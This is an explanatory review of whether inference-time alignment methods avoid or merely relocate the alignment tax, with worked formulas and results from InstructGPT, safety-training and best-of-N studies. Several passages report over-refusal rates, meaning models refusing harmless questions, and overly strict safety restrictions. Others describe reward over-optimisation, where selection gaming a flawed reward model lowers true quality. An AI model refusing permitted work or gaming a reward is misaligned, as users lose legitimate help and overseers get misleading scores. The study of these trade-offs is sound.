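# Do inference-time alignment methods remove the alignment tax or relocate it?

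## What an alignment tax is and where its costs can appear

An alignment tax is whatever is lost or spent in making an AI model behave as intended, compared with the same model without that effort. Its best-known form is the performance tax, meaning worse results on useful tasks, but computing time, staff, money and delay count too. Developers usually align a language model by training it further, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. An inference-time method leaves the weights unchanged and alters the output while people are using the model. It may add text to the request, choose among several answers, or block some of them. Because the weights stay the same, no training run can overwrite what the model has learned. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main advantages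 of such methods, along with savings in data and computing. It also lists added delay as an open problem, so part of the tax may only have moved.

### How a language model comes to follow instructions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole response y to a request x is therefore a product, which Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, take as their starting point:

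p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

An inference-time method can change the request x, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes to get each probability), the probabilities, or the finished response y.

A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly from the web, and it continues a request as readily as it answers one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of further story assignments. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, wrote the story. Models like InstructGPT are called instruct models, and today's have usually also been trained to refuse harmful requests.

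To make InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, which it used to train GPT-3, and to rank competing outputs. It used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and estimates, as a number, how much people would like the response. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers. The reward model only approximates human judgement, which is itself inconsistent, as the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Relying too heavily on such a score to choose responses leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

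Researchers measure how far a method has moved a model's behaviour with the KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over responses, it is the sum over all responses y of P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y)). It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as P puts more weight on responses that Q makes unlikely. If a model used to choose between two answers at even odds and now picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence of the new behaviour (P) from the old (Q) is about 0.37 in natural-log units. In training, developers often penalise this quantity to keep a model near its starting point.

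A jailbreak is a request worded or disguised so that a model fulfils what it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, that a model fulfils. Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses harmless requests.

### Where the phrase comes from

The idea first appeared as an estimate of extra development time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) compares two imaginary projects to build an artificial general intelligence, one that hurries but is careful and one that cuts every corner. He argued that the careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. He reasoned mostly from ordinary engineering, where space probes, secure operating systems and hospital equipment all take much more work than versions that are allowed to fail.

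The earliest use of the phrase "alignment tax" recorded in Wiktionary's entry is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who, according to the entry, credited the notion to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and an AI that is competent, and said that the tax "is intended to capture that gap". On his overview slide, posted as *AI Alignment Landscape*, the tax covers only alignment, not the work of making a system competent. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Alignment tax*, he saw two ways to respond: get people to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination, or reduce it through technical work, which is what inference-time methods attempt to do.

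Once researchers had large models to test, they began using "alignment tax" more narrowly, for losses they could measure on a benchmark. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to InstructGPT's lower scores on some public test sets, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) defines it purely as lost performance. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a similar name for a different effect, in which pushing a model towards one value shifts its behaviour on others. The page *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, keeps the wide sense, which covers developer time, extra computing and lost performance. Only the wide sense is adequate for inference-time methods, because the narrow one excludes most of their likely drawbacks.

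### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, divided these costs into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay posted to LessWrong in January 2023. A performance tax is a drop in some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' time, computing and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a finished base model and a sufficiently aligned one. Leike wrote that this took about nine months for GPT-3, and that his team could do it in three by the time of the essay.

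Leike cared about the size of these taxes because it determines whether anyone adopts the technique. Customers of a language model can switch suppliers easily, so even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. The tax can also be negative. Leike thought it was for most uses of InstructGPT, because base models are so awkward to use.

He also proposed a way to measure lost performance and extra computing on one scale. Suppose alignment lowers a model's score on some capability from Z to Z′. If the developer can restore the score to Z by using T% more computing at inference time, the alignment tax is T%. For example, the tax is 100% if the developer must always sample two answers and keep the better one (best-of-2), because the original model would have produced only one.

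His next example is sampling four answers on 10% of tasks, which he puts at 4 × 10% = 40%. Counted the same way as best-of-2, it should be 30%. Nine requests in ten need one answer and the tenth needs four, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per request, or 30% more than one answer each. The 40% figure is correct only if the four samples are in addition to a first attempt, as in a system that answers every request once and draws four new answers for the tenth of requests where it detects a poor one. Neither figure includes the computing needed to judge which answer is best.

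The conversion also has a limit. If a model has lost an ability altogether, or always refuses a certain harmless question, extra samples cannot restore the original performance, and T has no finite value. Where the conversion does apply, a method can carry a large tax without any performance tax. For example, a system that needs best-of-2 to match the original model's scores shows no loss on any benchmark but costs twice as much to run.

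How much a run-time tax matters depends on the volume of use. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. (Leike's rough guess for the whole development cost, including people, was 5–20%.) OpenAI did that training once, but a run-time tax applies to every request. By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it writes. At that rate, a 100% run-time tax on a model with GPT-3's 175 billion weights exceeds 60 petaflop/s-days after about 15 billion tokens. A service with a million users who each receive 500 tokens a day reaches that total in a month.

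An early experiment at Anthropic shows a cost moving in the other direction, from run time back to development. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) aligned base models using only a prompt, which contained 4,600 words of invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. With the prompt in place, their smaller models got worse at writing code, while those with 13 and 52 billion weights got better, so the large models had no performance tax on that test. But the prompt filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens the models could take in at once, and without special measures it also took computing and memory to process. The team then trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there, by minimising a KL divergence, which freed the space. This may have slightly reduced quality, since contractors preferred the version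 with the real prompt about 53% of the time.

### Five places to look for a cost

Leike's categories suit a developer who trains a model and then releases it. Inference-time methods can go wrong in more ways, so it helps to check each one in five places.

The first place an alignment tax can appear is in a model's abilities, which here include knowledge, reasoning, coding and willingness to answer harmless questions. A single average can hide large differences. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, raising an alignment setting from 0 to 2 on Qwen2.5-7B increased its truthfulness score from 56 to 61 but lowered its school mathematics score from 82 to 66. The same change lowered Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score by only two points. The paper describes the overall loss in reasoning as slight, which is fair for Llama but hard to accept for Qwen, given its 16-point drop.

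Run-time cost is the extra computation, delay, memory or tokens that each request needs. Pan and colleagues compare eight types of method and give none a pass mark for real-time efficiency. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on training-free methods and found that only a few quantify delay or memory.

An alignment tax can also appear as lower reliability when conditions change. A method that works on the prompts and model its inventors chose may do little, or do harm, on others. Pan and colleagues think inference-time methods are prone to this because they cannot draw on the large alignment datasets used in training, and so have less exposure to hard or unusual cases. Published tests do not settle how reliable these methods are across models. About half of the methods that Si and colleagues reviewed had no results on models above 12 billion weights, and most of the studies used a single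 model family, Llama.

Range of use means the requests, languages, conversation lengths and kinds of model access for which a method still works. Askell and colleagues' prompt shortened the conversations their models could hold. Other methods need to read or alter activations, so people who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't use them.

The last place a cost can appear is in resistance to misuse. This has had the most attention, and 22 of the 27 papers aim to reduce unsafe outputs or the success of jailbreaks. Their tests rarely cover what happens when the frozen model's weights are public. Anyone can then run the model without the added protection, and it will behave as it did before the protection was added.

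### The choice of baseline

All five costs are measured relative to a baseline model, so the cost of the same method can look larger or smaller depending on the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. A better prompt therefore achieved a good part of the apparent gain from training without changing the model's weights.

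Pan and colleagues ran a small comparison whose conclusion depends on the choice. They added inference-time methods, one at a time, to the instruct model Llama 2 7B chat and compared them with SafeDecoding, which they class as fine-tuning. They tested each version on 500 adversarial attacks and 753 harmless questions.

| Llama 2 7B chat with | Attacks resisted | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
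| nothing added | 37.6% | 5.1% |
| URIAL (examples in the prompt) | 66.6% | 15.9% |
| SCANS (steering of activations) | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| RA-LLM (filtering) | 98.0% | 36.1% |
| SafeDecoding (fine-tuned rival) | 94.6% | 54.4% |

RA-LLM's over-refusal rate is seven times that of the unmodified model, but 18 percentage points lower than SafeDecoding's. Pan and colleagues rely on the comparison with SafeDecoding to conclude that training-free methods do less damage. A user deciding whether to add a filter to an existing chat model needs the comparison with the unmodified model. The numbers deserve some caution because they come from one small model and a keyword-based count of refusals. URIAL was also designed for base models, so its result on a chat model is weak evidence of how well it performs in its intended use.

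When an inference-time method is applied to a frozen instruct model, the developer has already spent money on alignment training, and the model may have lost some ability as a result. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may need some fine-tuning before training-free methods work on it at all. Only a method that starts from a base model can claim to have avoided both the expense and any loss of ability from alignment training, and it should be judged by how close it comes to the instruct model.

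### The methods

Six families of inference-time method cover most of the field:

- Best-of-N sampling draws several complete answers from the frozen model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest.
- Reward-guided decoding uses such a score earlier, to shift the choice of each token while the answer is still being written.
- In-context alignment puts instructions and a few example exchanges in front of the request, so that a base model continues in the manner of an assistant.
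- Activation steering adds a direction, the steering vector, to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour one way.
- Rewriting passes the finished answer to a second model, which corrects it.
- Filtering places a check before or after the model that blocks harmful requests or answers.

Rewriting and filtering are wrappers, meaning separate components placed around a model. Neither they nor in-context alignment need access to the model's internals, and best-of-N needs only the finished answers. Guided decoding needs at least the token probabilities, and steering needs the weights.

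Some "inference-time" methods still depend on training. Si and colleagues study only methods that involve no gradient-based training, even of an auxiliary part such as a guardrail. This excludes methods that use a trained reward model, rewriting model or filter, as four of the six families normally do. Those four keep the main model frozen but still have a development tax in the data, labour and computing used to train the added component.

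## What alignment training costs, and which part a frozen model can avoid

The best-known measurements of a performance tax come from the InstructGPT paper. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and the models they trained from it on public language tasks. The first version they trained by reinforcement learning did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. They then changed the procedure so that each update also trained the model to predict text like GPT-3's original training data, and called the result InstructGPT. The table shows scores out of 100 for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

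| Test | GPT-3 | First version | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (does one statement follow from another?) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The repair recovered most of what the first version had lost but roughly doubled the training time. The team also tried a simpler remedy on its smallest model, raising the penalty on KL divergence to 100 times its usual strength, but the reading scores did not recover and the reward dropped sharply.

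InstructGPT's performance loss also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, it scored 15.2 on DROP against GPT-3's 27.5, but including four examples in the prompt cut the gap from 12 points to 2. Much of the ability was evidently still there. InstructGPT may have stopped giving answers in the short form that the test marks as correct.

### Reasoning models after safety training

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They compared two datasets. SafeChain has long reasoning before each response, while DirectRefusal has a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. They measured accuracy on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test, and counted harmful answers to 1,000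 new questions.

| s1.1-32B | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The ordinary instruct model that s1.1-32B was built from averaged 40.8%, so DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. The loss from SafeChain is less certain. One of the three tests, the 2024 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, so the ten-point fall there amounts to three problems. On a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the science score by one point but reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The SafeChain paper had reported better reasoning on some tests after training on it, which Huang and colleagues could not reproduce.

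This procedure is cruder than a commercial one because its training data contained only harmful questions, whereas DeepSeek reports refining R1's reasoning and safety in the same final stage. DirectRefusal also trains a model to reason briefly, which could lower mathematics scores by itself. But brevity can't fully explain the lower scores, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off.

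Researchers were still working on the problem in late 2026. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, and tries to prevent it by training with several automatically checkable rewards. *SafeSteer* (2026), a training method despite its name, reports no safety tax. Part of its evidence is that the model's internal state barely changed on 300 everyday prompts. This is weak evidence about the quality of the answers, because the comparison uses a two-dimensional summary of the state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

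### Confidence and variety

Accuracy scores can miss damage to a model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives 70% probability are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports this error for seven base models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, and for their instruct versions, on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions.

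Accuracy changed by three points or less in either direction, but calibration got much worse in all seven pairs. Calibration error was between 0.02 and 0.07 in the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 in the instruct models. On the graduate-level science questions, Gemma's average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% with no matching gain in accuracy. Users of such a model lose a useful signal of when to check its answers. The instruct models also gave less varied answers to open-ended prompts.

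Post-training can greatly improve the same models' scores. Gemma 3 12B went from 19% to 77% on a test of following explicit instructions, and from 16% to 56% on hard competition mathematics. Alignment doesn't account for all of these gains, since developers also use post-training to teach mathematics and other skills. InstructGPT's gains are easier to attribute to alignment. Training raised its share of true and informative answers from 25% to 69% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, so the performance tax on that test was negative.

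### The distribution that training aims at

Working out which losses a frozen model could escape requires knowing what alignment training would produce if it worked perfectly. In the standard form of reinforcement learning, the developer looks for a new distribution π over responses that earns a high reward R without moving far from the original distribution π₀. A number β sets the price of moving. For a given request, the aim is to maximise

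Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where the probabilities π(y) sum to 1.

The second sum is the KL divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short solution. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

R(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials then gives the optimum:

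π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the original distribution tilted towards responses with high reward. Here is an example with three possible responses and β = 1.

| Answer | Original probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
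| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 at a KL divergence of 0.30, so the objective is about 0.77. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.5. Always giving answer C would raise the reward to 2 but the divergence to 2.30, for a total of −0.30. If β is only 0.1, the penalty for divergence is small, and the best distribution gives C a probability of 99.99%.

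The formula doesn't require new weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same objective for a frozen model, adds a limit on harmfulness, and derives the same kind of tilted distribution. In principle, a program could draw a very large number of answers from the frozen model and return one with probability proportional to exp(R/β). Best-of-N sampling is a rougher version, since it always returns the highest-scoring answer.

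Reward-guided decoding applies the tilt token by token. It adds w · reward to the log-probability of each candidate token, which multiplies the token's probability by exp(w · reward), so w corresponds to 1/β. Chittepu and colleagues point out that this is a heuristic. The exact rule would weight each token by the average of exp(R/β) over all the ways the frozen model might finish the answer, which are far too many to compute. Guided decoding therefore has the same target as training but introduces its own approximation errors.

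### The case for freezing the weights

A shared target makes it possible to split the performance tax in two. Let S be the score on some test. Then

S(original) − S(trained) = [S(original) − S(target)] + [S(target) − S(trained)]

The first bracket is the loss that a model would have even if it matched the target exactly. The second is whatever training did beyond that, including forgetting. The case for inference-time methods rests on three premises:

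1. Some of the measured loss comes from changing the weights, which can disturb abilities that have nothing to do with the reward.
2. A frozen model keeps those abilities.
3. The remaining loss belongs to the target, and any method that reaches the same target has it too.

If all three hold, freezing the weights avoids the damage done by training but not the losses that come from the target itself. Suppose the reward model gives every answer to a mathematics problem the same score. The formula then leaves the original probabilities unchanged, so any drop in mathematics performance after training comes from the change in weights. If the reward model instead gives higher scores to refusals for all chemistry questions, a frozen model guided by it will refuse them, just as a trained model would.

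### How much of the loss is forgetting

Few studies separate forgetting from the losses that the alignment target itself requires. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines forgetting as the whole drop in average benchmark score, which includes both. Attempts to restore lost abilities are more informative, because if one succeeds without reducing alignment, the target did not require that loss.

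InstructGPT passes this test fairly well, because mixing in the old kind of text restored most scores with little loss of reward. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, looked for the interference directly. At intervals during safety training, they computed the directions in which a weight change would most affect general tasks such as reasoning and coding. They then removed the part of each safety update that lay along those directions. The average gain over their safety and ability tests rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Interference is therefore probably a real cause, but the average mixes safety with ability, so it can't show how much of the lost ability interference explains. Sun and colleagues also list other causes, including badly specified objectives and poorly set thresholds for refusal.

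Another remedy is to average the model's weights from before and after alignment. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B on its own highest-scoring answers and saw translation and reading comprehension fall as the reward rose. They compared several remedies, including early stopping and penalties on weight changes, and simple averaging gave nearly the best trade-off between reward and these abilities throughout. On two of three benchmarks, it also beat retraining on old data, with up to four times as much old data as alignment data.

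For Zephyr-7B-β, an aligned chat model, Lin and colleagues chose a separate averaging ratio for each group of layers. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9. The gains are small, but since both numbers went up, at least some of the earlier loss was unnecessary for alignment. In most of their experiments, averaging reduced reward somewhat, and they say that the tax "has not been fully eliminated".

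Averaging a base model with its instruct version can't measure forgetting precisely, because it moves the whole model back towards its earlier behaviour and undoes alignment along with damage. In Hu and colleagues' results, an equal mix of the base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B scored 44.1% on MMLU-Pro, better than either the base model (42.4%) or the instruct model (39.8%), and had half the instruct model's calibration error. But its instruction-following score fell from the instruct model's 77% to 48%. Even with 90% of the weight on the instruct model, the pass rate on a toxicity test fell from 86.4% to 58.2%.

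Fine-tuning for specialised subjects gives further evidence that much of the damage is collateral. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that 13 of 14 fine-tuning runs caused a collapse on at least one unrelated benchmark. A few strong components of the weight change carried the new skill, while the rest looked like random noise, and editing the change afterwards recovered lost abilities without retraining. The damage can also vary widely between tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), preference training left a model's ability to extract information intact and lowered its score by 3.5 points on a task with structured output, but ruined its performance on a routing task. The damage seemed worst where the task's format clashed with the style the preference data rewarded, though three tasks are too few to establish the cause.

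Forgetting also tends to increase when the training target is further from the original model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of example answers. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged while imitation damaged them. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task predicted the damage, with a fitted curve accounting for 96% of the variation in a toy image experiment and 71% in the language models. Training toward a closer target can therefore shrink the part of the tax that freezing would avoid.

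Ouyang and colleagues could not repair InstructGPT with a stronger KL penalty, which seems to conflict with this. The penalty may have failed because the small model in that experiment had already lost 12 points on SQuAD during the earlier imitation stage of training.

### Does a frozen model keep its abilities?

Freezing certainly preserves what the weights store. Specialised fine-tuning again provides the most direct test of whether it also preserves performance. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning cut general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. One model acknowledged 99.6% of queries that were not about food before it was trained on nutrition, and 10.7% afterwards. The paper's method gives the fine-tuned model's answer to the unchanged parent model as context for its own answer. This kept the new skill and lost much less of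 the old ones. However, two models must answer each request, so the method avoids some of the loss in ability by using more computation at run time.

However, freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that it will perform as well as before. In a controlled experiment in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, but recovery tests indicated that the model still had the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites work in which changing the prompt alone restored lost abilities. If training can hide an ability without erasing it, so can an inference-time method. For example, Anthropic's smaller models wrote worse code with the assistant prompt in place.

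### Losses that belong to the target

Loss of variety is the best-supported case of a loss in the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two responses under the tilted distribution:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

With β at 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If two good answers have equal rewards, their relative odds don't change at any β, so one that the original model rarely gave remains rare relative to the other. Variety collapses even if training reaches its target perfectly, and a frozen model sampling from the same target would lose it too. To counter this, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but unlikely answers, which changes the target.

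Overconfidence can arise in the same way. A calibrated model might give one of two answers a probability of 60%, and that answer would be right 60% of the time. If the reward model scores it one point higher than the other answer and β is 0.2, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 223 and the confidence to 99.6%, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Hu and colleagues' experiment does not separate this effect from other changes in the weights. One advantage of a frozen model is that the developer can still read the original, better calibrated probabilities.

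Freezing the model doesn't fix a flawed reward. According to work cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour conventional answers even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly has the same bias, and more data doesn't remove it. Over-optimisation is therefore a risk even when the weights are frozen.

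Restrictions on use are also a loss in the target, sometimes a deliberate one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose strict safety measures made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Competitors with fewer restrictions became more widely used, although he notes that they differed in other ways too. Moving the same restrictions from the weights to a filter would not have made those legitimate uses any easier.

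### Methods without a tilted target

The argument applies to best-of-N sampling and guided decoding because both use a reward to adjust the frozen model's probabilities. Prompts, steering and most filters work differently.

A prompt has no explicit reward and no β. It changes the request, and the output follows the model's distribution given the longer text. No formula gives the distance between that distribution and the original, or predicts which abilities will be affected, so both can only be determined by testing.

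Activation steering doesn't change the stored weights, but adding the same vector to a layer on every request has the same effect as adding a constant term to that layer. It therefore acts like a small weight change and can interfere with unrelated abilities much as training does.

A filter that draws new answers until one passes would be an extreme case of tilting, with a reward of minus infinity for everything it blocks. Most filters return a refusal instead. When both the request and the answer pass, the user gets what the frozen model would have written, so the performance tax comes only from harmless requests and answers that the filter blocks by mistake.

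## Sampling many answers and keeping the best

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to choose among finished answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, set it out in three steps (they are a different team from the one behind *Safety Tax*):

1. Draw N answers to the request from the frozen model, each independently of the others.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
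3. Return the answer with the highest score.

The procedure needs only finished answers, so few methods can be used more widely. It works even through a company's interface. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that uses drivers' feedback to improve an in-car assistant made by someone else. The procedure takes extra computing, and a poor reward model can also reduce accuracy, even though the weights never change.

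### What N answers cost and what they buy

Best-of-N generates and scores N answers for every request. Reading an answer takes about as much arithmetic per weight as writing it, so a reward model one-fifth the size of the main model adds about 20% to the computation. Best-of-16 then takes 16 × 1.2 = 19.2 times as much computation as a single answer, or 32 times as much if the reward model is as large as the main model. A service with enough machines can generate all the answers at once, which limits the delay. But users can't watch the answer appear word by word, because the service can't choose which answer to return until it has scored them all.

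*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if no two answers have the same score, best-of-N multiplies the probability of each answer by N · u^(N−1), where u is the probability that the answer outscores a fresh one from the same model. At N = 16, an answer that outscores 99% of the model's answers becomes about 14 times as likely, and one that outscores only half of them becomes about 2,000 times less likely. No answer can become more than N times as likely as before.

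The KL divergence from the frozen model follows from this factor. It is the average, over the answers that best-of-N returns, of the factor's logarithm:

log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u)

For the returned answers, the average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. Ties and repeated answers make the divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. The reward model scores the returned answer higher than a fresh one with probability N/(N + 1).

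| N | Returned answer beats a fresh one | KL divergence (natural-log units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 |

Returns diminish quickly. Sampling 64 answers instead of 16 takes four times the compute and adds about four points to the win rate. The formula also relates best-of-N to the tilted distribution that alignment training aims at. Because the factor u^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1) · log u), best-of-N samples exactly from a tilted distribution with reward log u and β = 1/(N − 1).

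### Coverage

Choosing among answers helps only if at least one of them is good. Suppose a share p of the frozen model's answers to a request are good. The chance that N draws are all bad is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one good answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Here is how many draws it takes to make that chance 95%:

| Share of good answers | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

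*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses a slightly looser rule, (1/p) · log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable chance of failure. For a 5% chance of failure, it gives 15, 300 and 2,996 samples.

Coverage is the probability that the frozen model already gives to good responses. A base model that usually continues a question with more questions has poor coverage of helpful answers, so finding one would take a very large number of samples. Best-of-N therefore needs far fewer samples on a model already trained to follow instructions.

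The reward model must also recognise the good answer, and Hanneke and colleagues study when it can learn to do so from rated examples alone. In their setting, every answer is either good or bad, and the developer starts with a set of possible rating rules that includes the correct one. If, for arbitrarily many pairs of answers, the set contains a rule for every way of picking the good answer in each pair, then no finite number of ratings guarantees success. Otherwise, a finite number is enough. Either way, collecting the ratings adds work during development.

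### A limit on every selection rule

Huang and colleagues prove that poor coverage and an inaccurate reward model together limit any method of this kind, however many answers it draws. Their result concerns a single request and uses three quantities:

- **Regret** is the average true quality of some better distribution of answers, π*, minus the average true quality of what the method returns.
- **The coverage coefficient**, C, is the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π*, where π₀ is the frozen model. A high value means that π* relies on answers the frozen model rarely gives.
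- **The reward-model error**, ε², is the average squared difference between the score and the true quality, over answers drawn from the frozen model.

If π* is the frozen model restricted to its good answers, C is 1/p, so a coefficient of 100 means the model gives one good answer in a hundred.

The theorem states that for any method, and any coefficient from 16 up to the largest possible, there are cases with

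regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that error, a coefficient of 16 gives a bound of ¼ · √0.16 = 0.1, and a coefficient of 100 gives ¼ · √1 = 0.25, a quarter of the scale.

This is because errors on rare answers barely affect a reward model's average error. Suppose one answer in a hundred is good, and the reward model is wrong by a full point on exactly those answers and right on all the others. Its average squared error is only 0.01, but a method that uses only the scores can't identify the good answers, however many answers it draws.

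The bound is a worst case. It guarantees that a bad combination of model, reward model and true quality exists, but not that such combinations are common, and it doesn't cover coefficients below 16. It also depends on the error measure. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not best-of-N's choices. They prefer to count how often the reward model picks the wrong answer from a pair.

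The bound does not result from freezing the weights, since coverage plays the same role in the theory of training on a fixed set of preferences. Huang and colleagues note that training with a suitable penalty can reach the same limit. This loss therefore belongs to the target and is not damage from training. A developer can reduce it by having people rate more of the rare answers, whether or not the model is frozen.

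### When more answers make things worse

Best-of-N also has a weakness of its own, which the invented example of the tilted distribution can illustrate. In that example, answers A, B and C had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose that only B is any good, with a true quality of 1, and that the reward model badly overrates C.

| N | Average score | Average true quality |
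|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

At first, extra draws mostly replace A with B. As N grows, C becomes almost certain to appear, and it is always selected when it does. This over-optimisation means that true quality peaks around N = 4 and is close to zero by N = 64.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They generated 20,000 answers per problem from several small open models and simulated best-of-N by drawing subsets. With OASST, the smallest of their four reward models, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the average score kept rising. Schweisthal and colleagues found this pattern again with three models and 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 problems.

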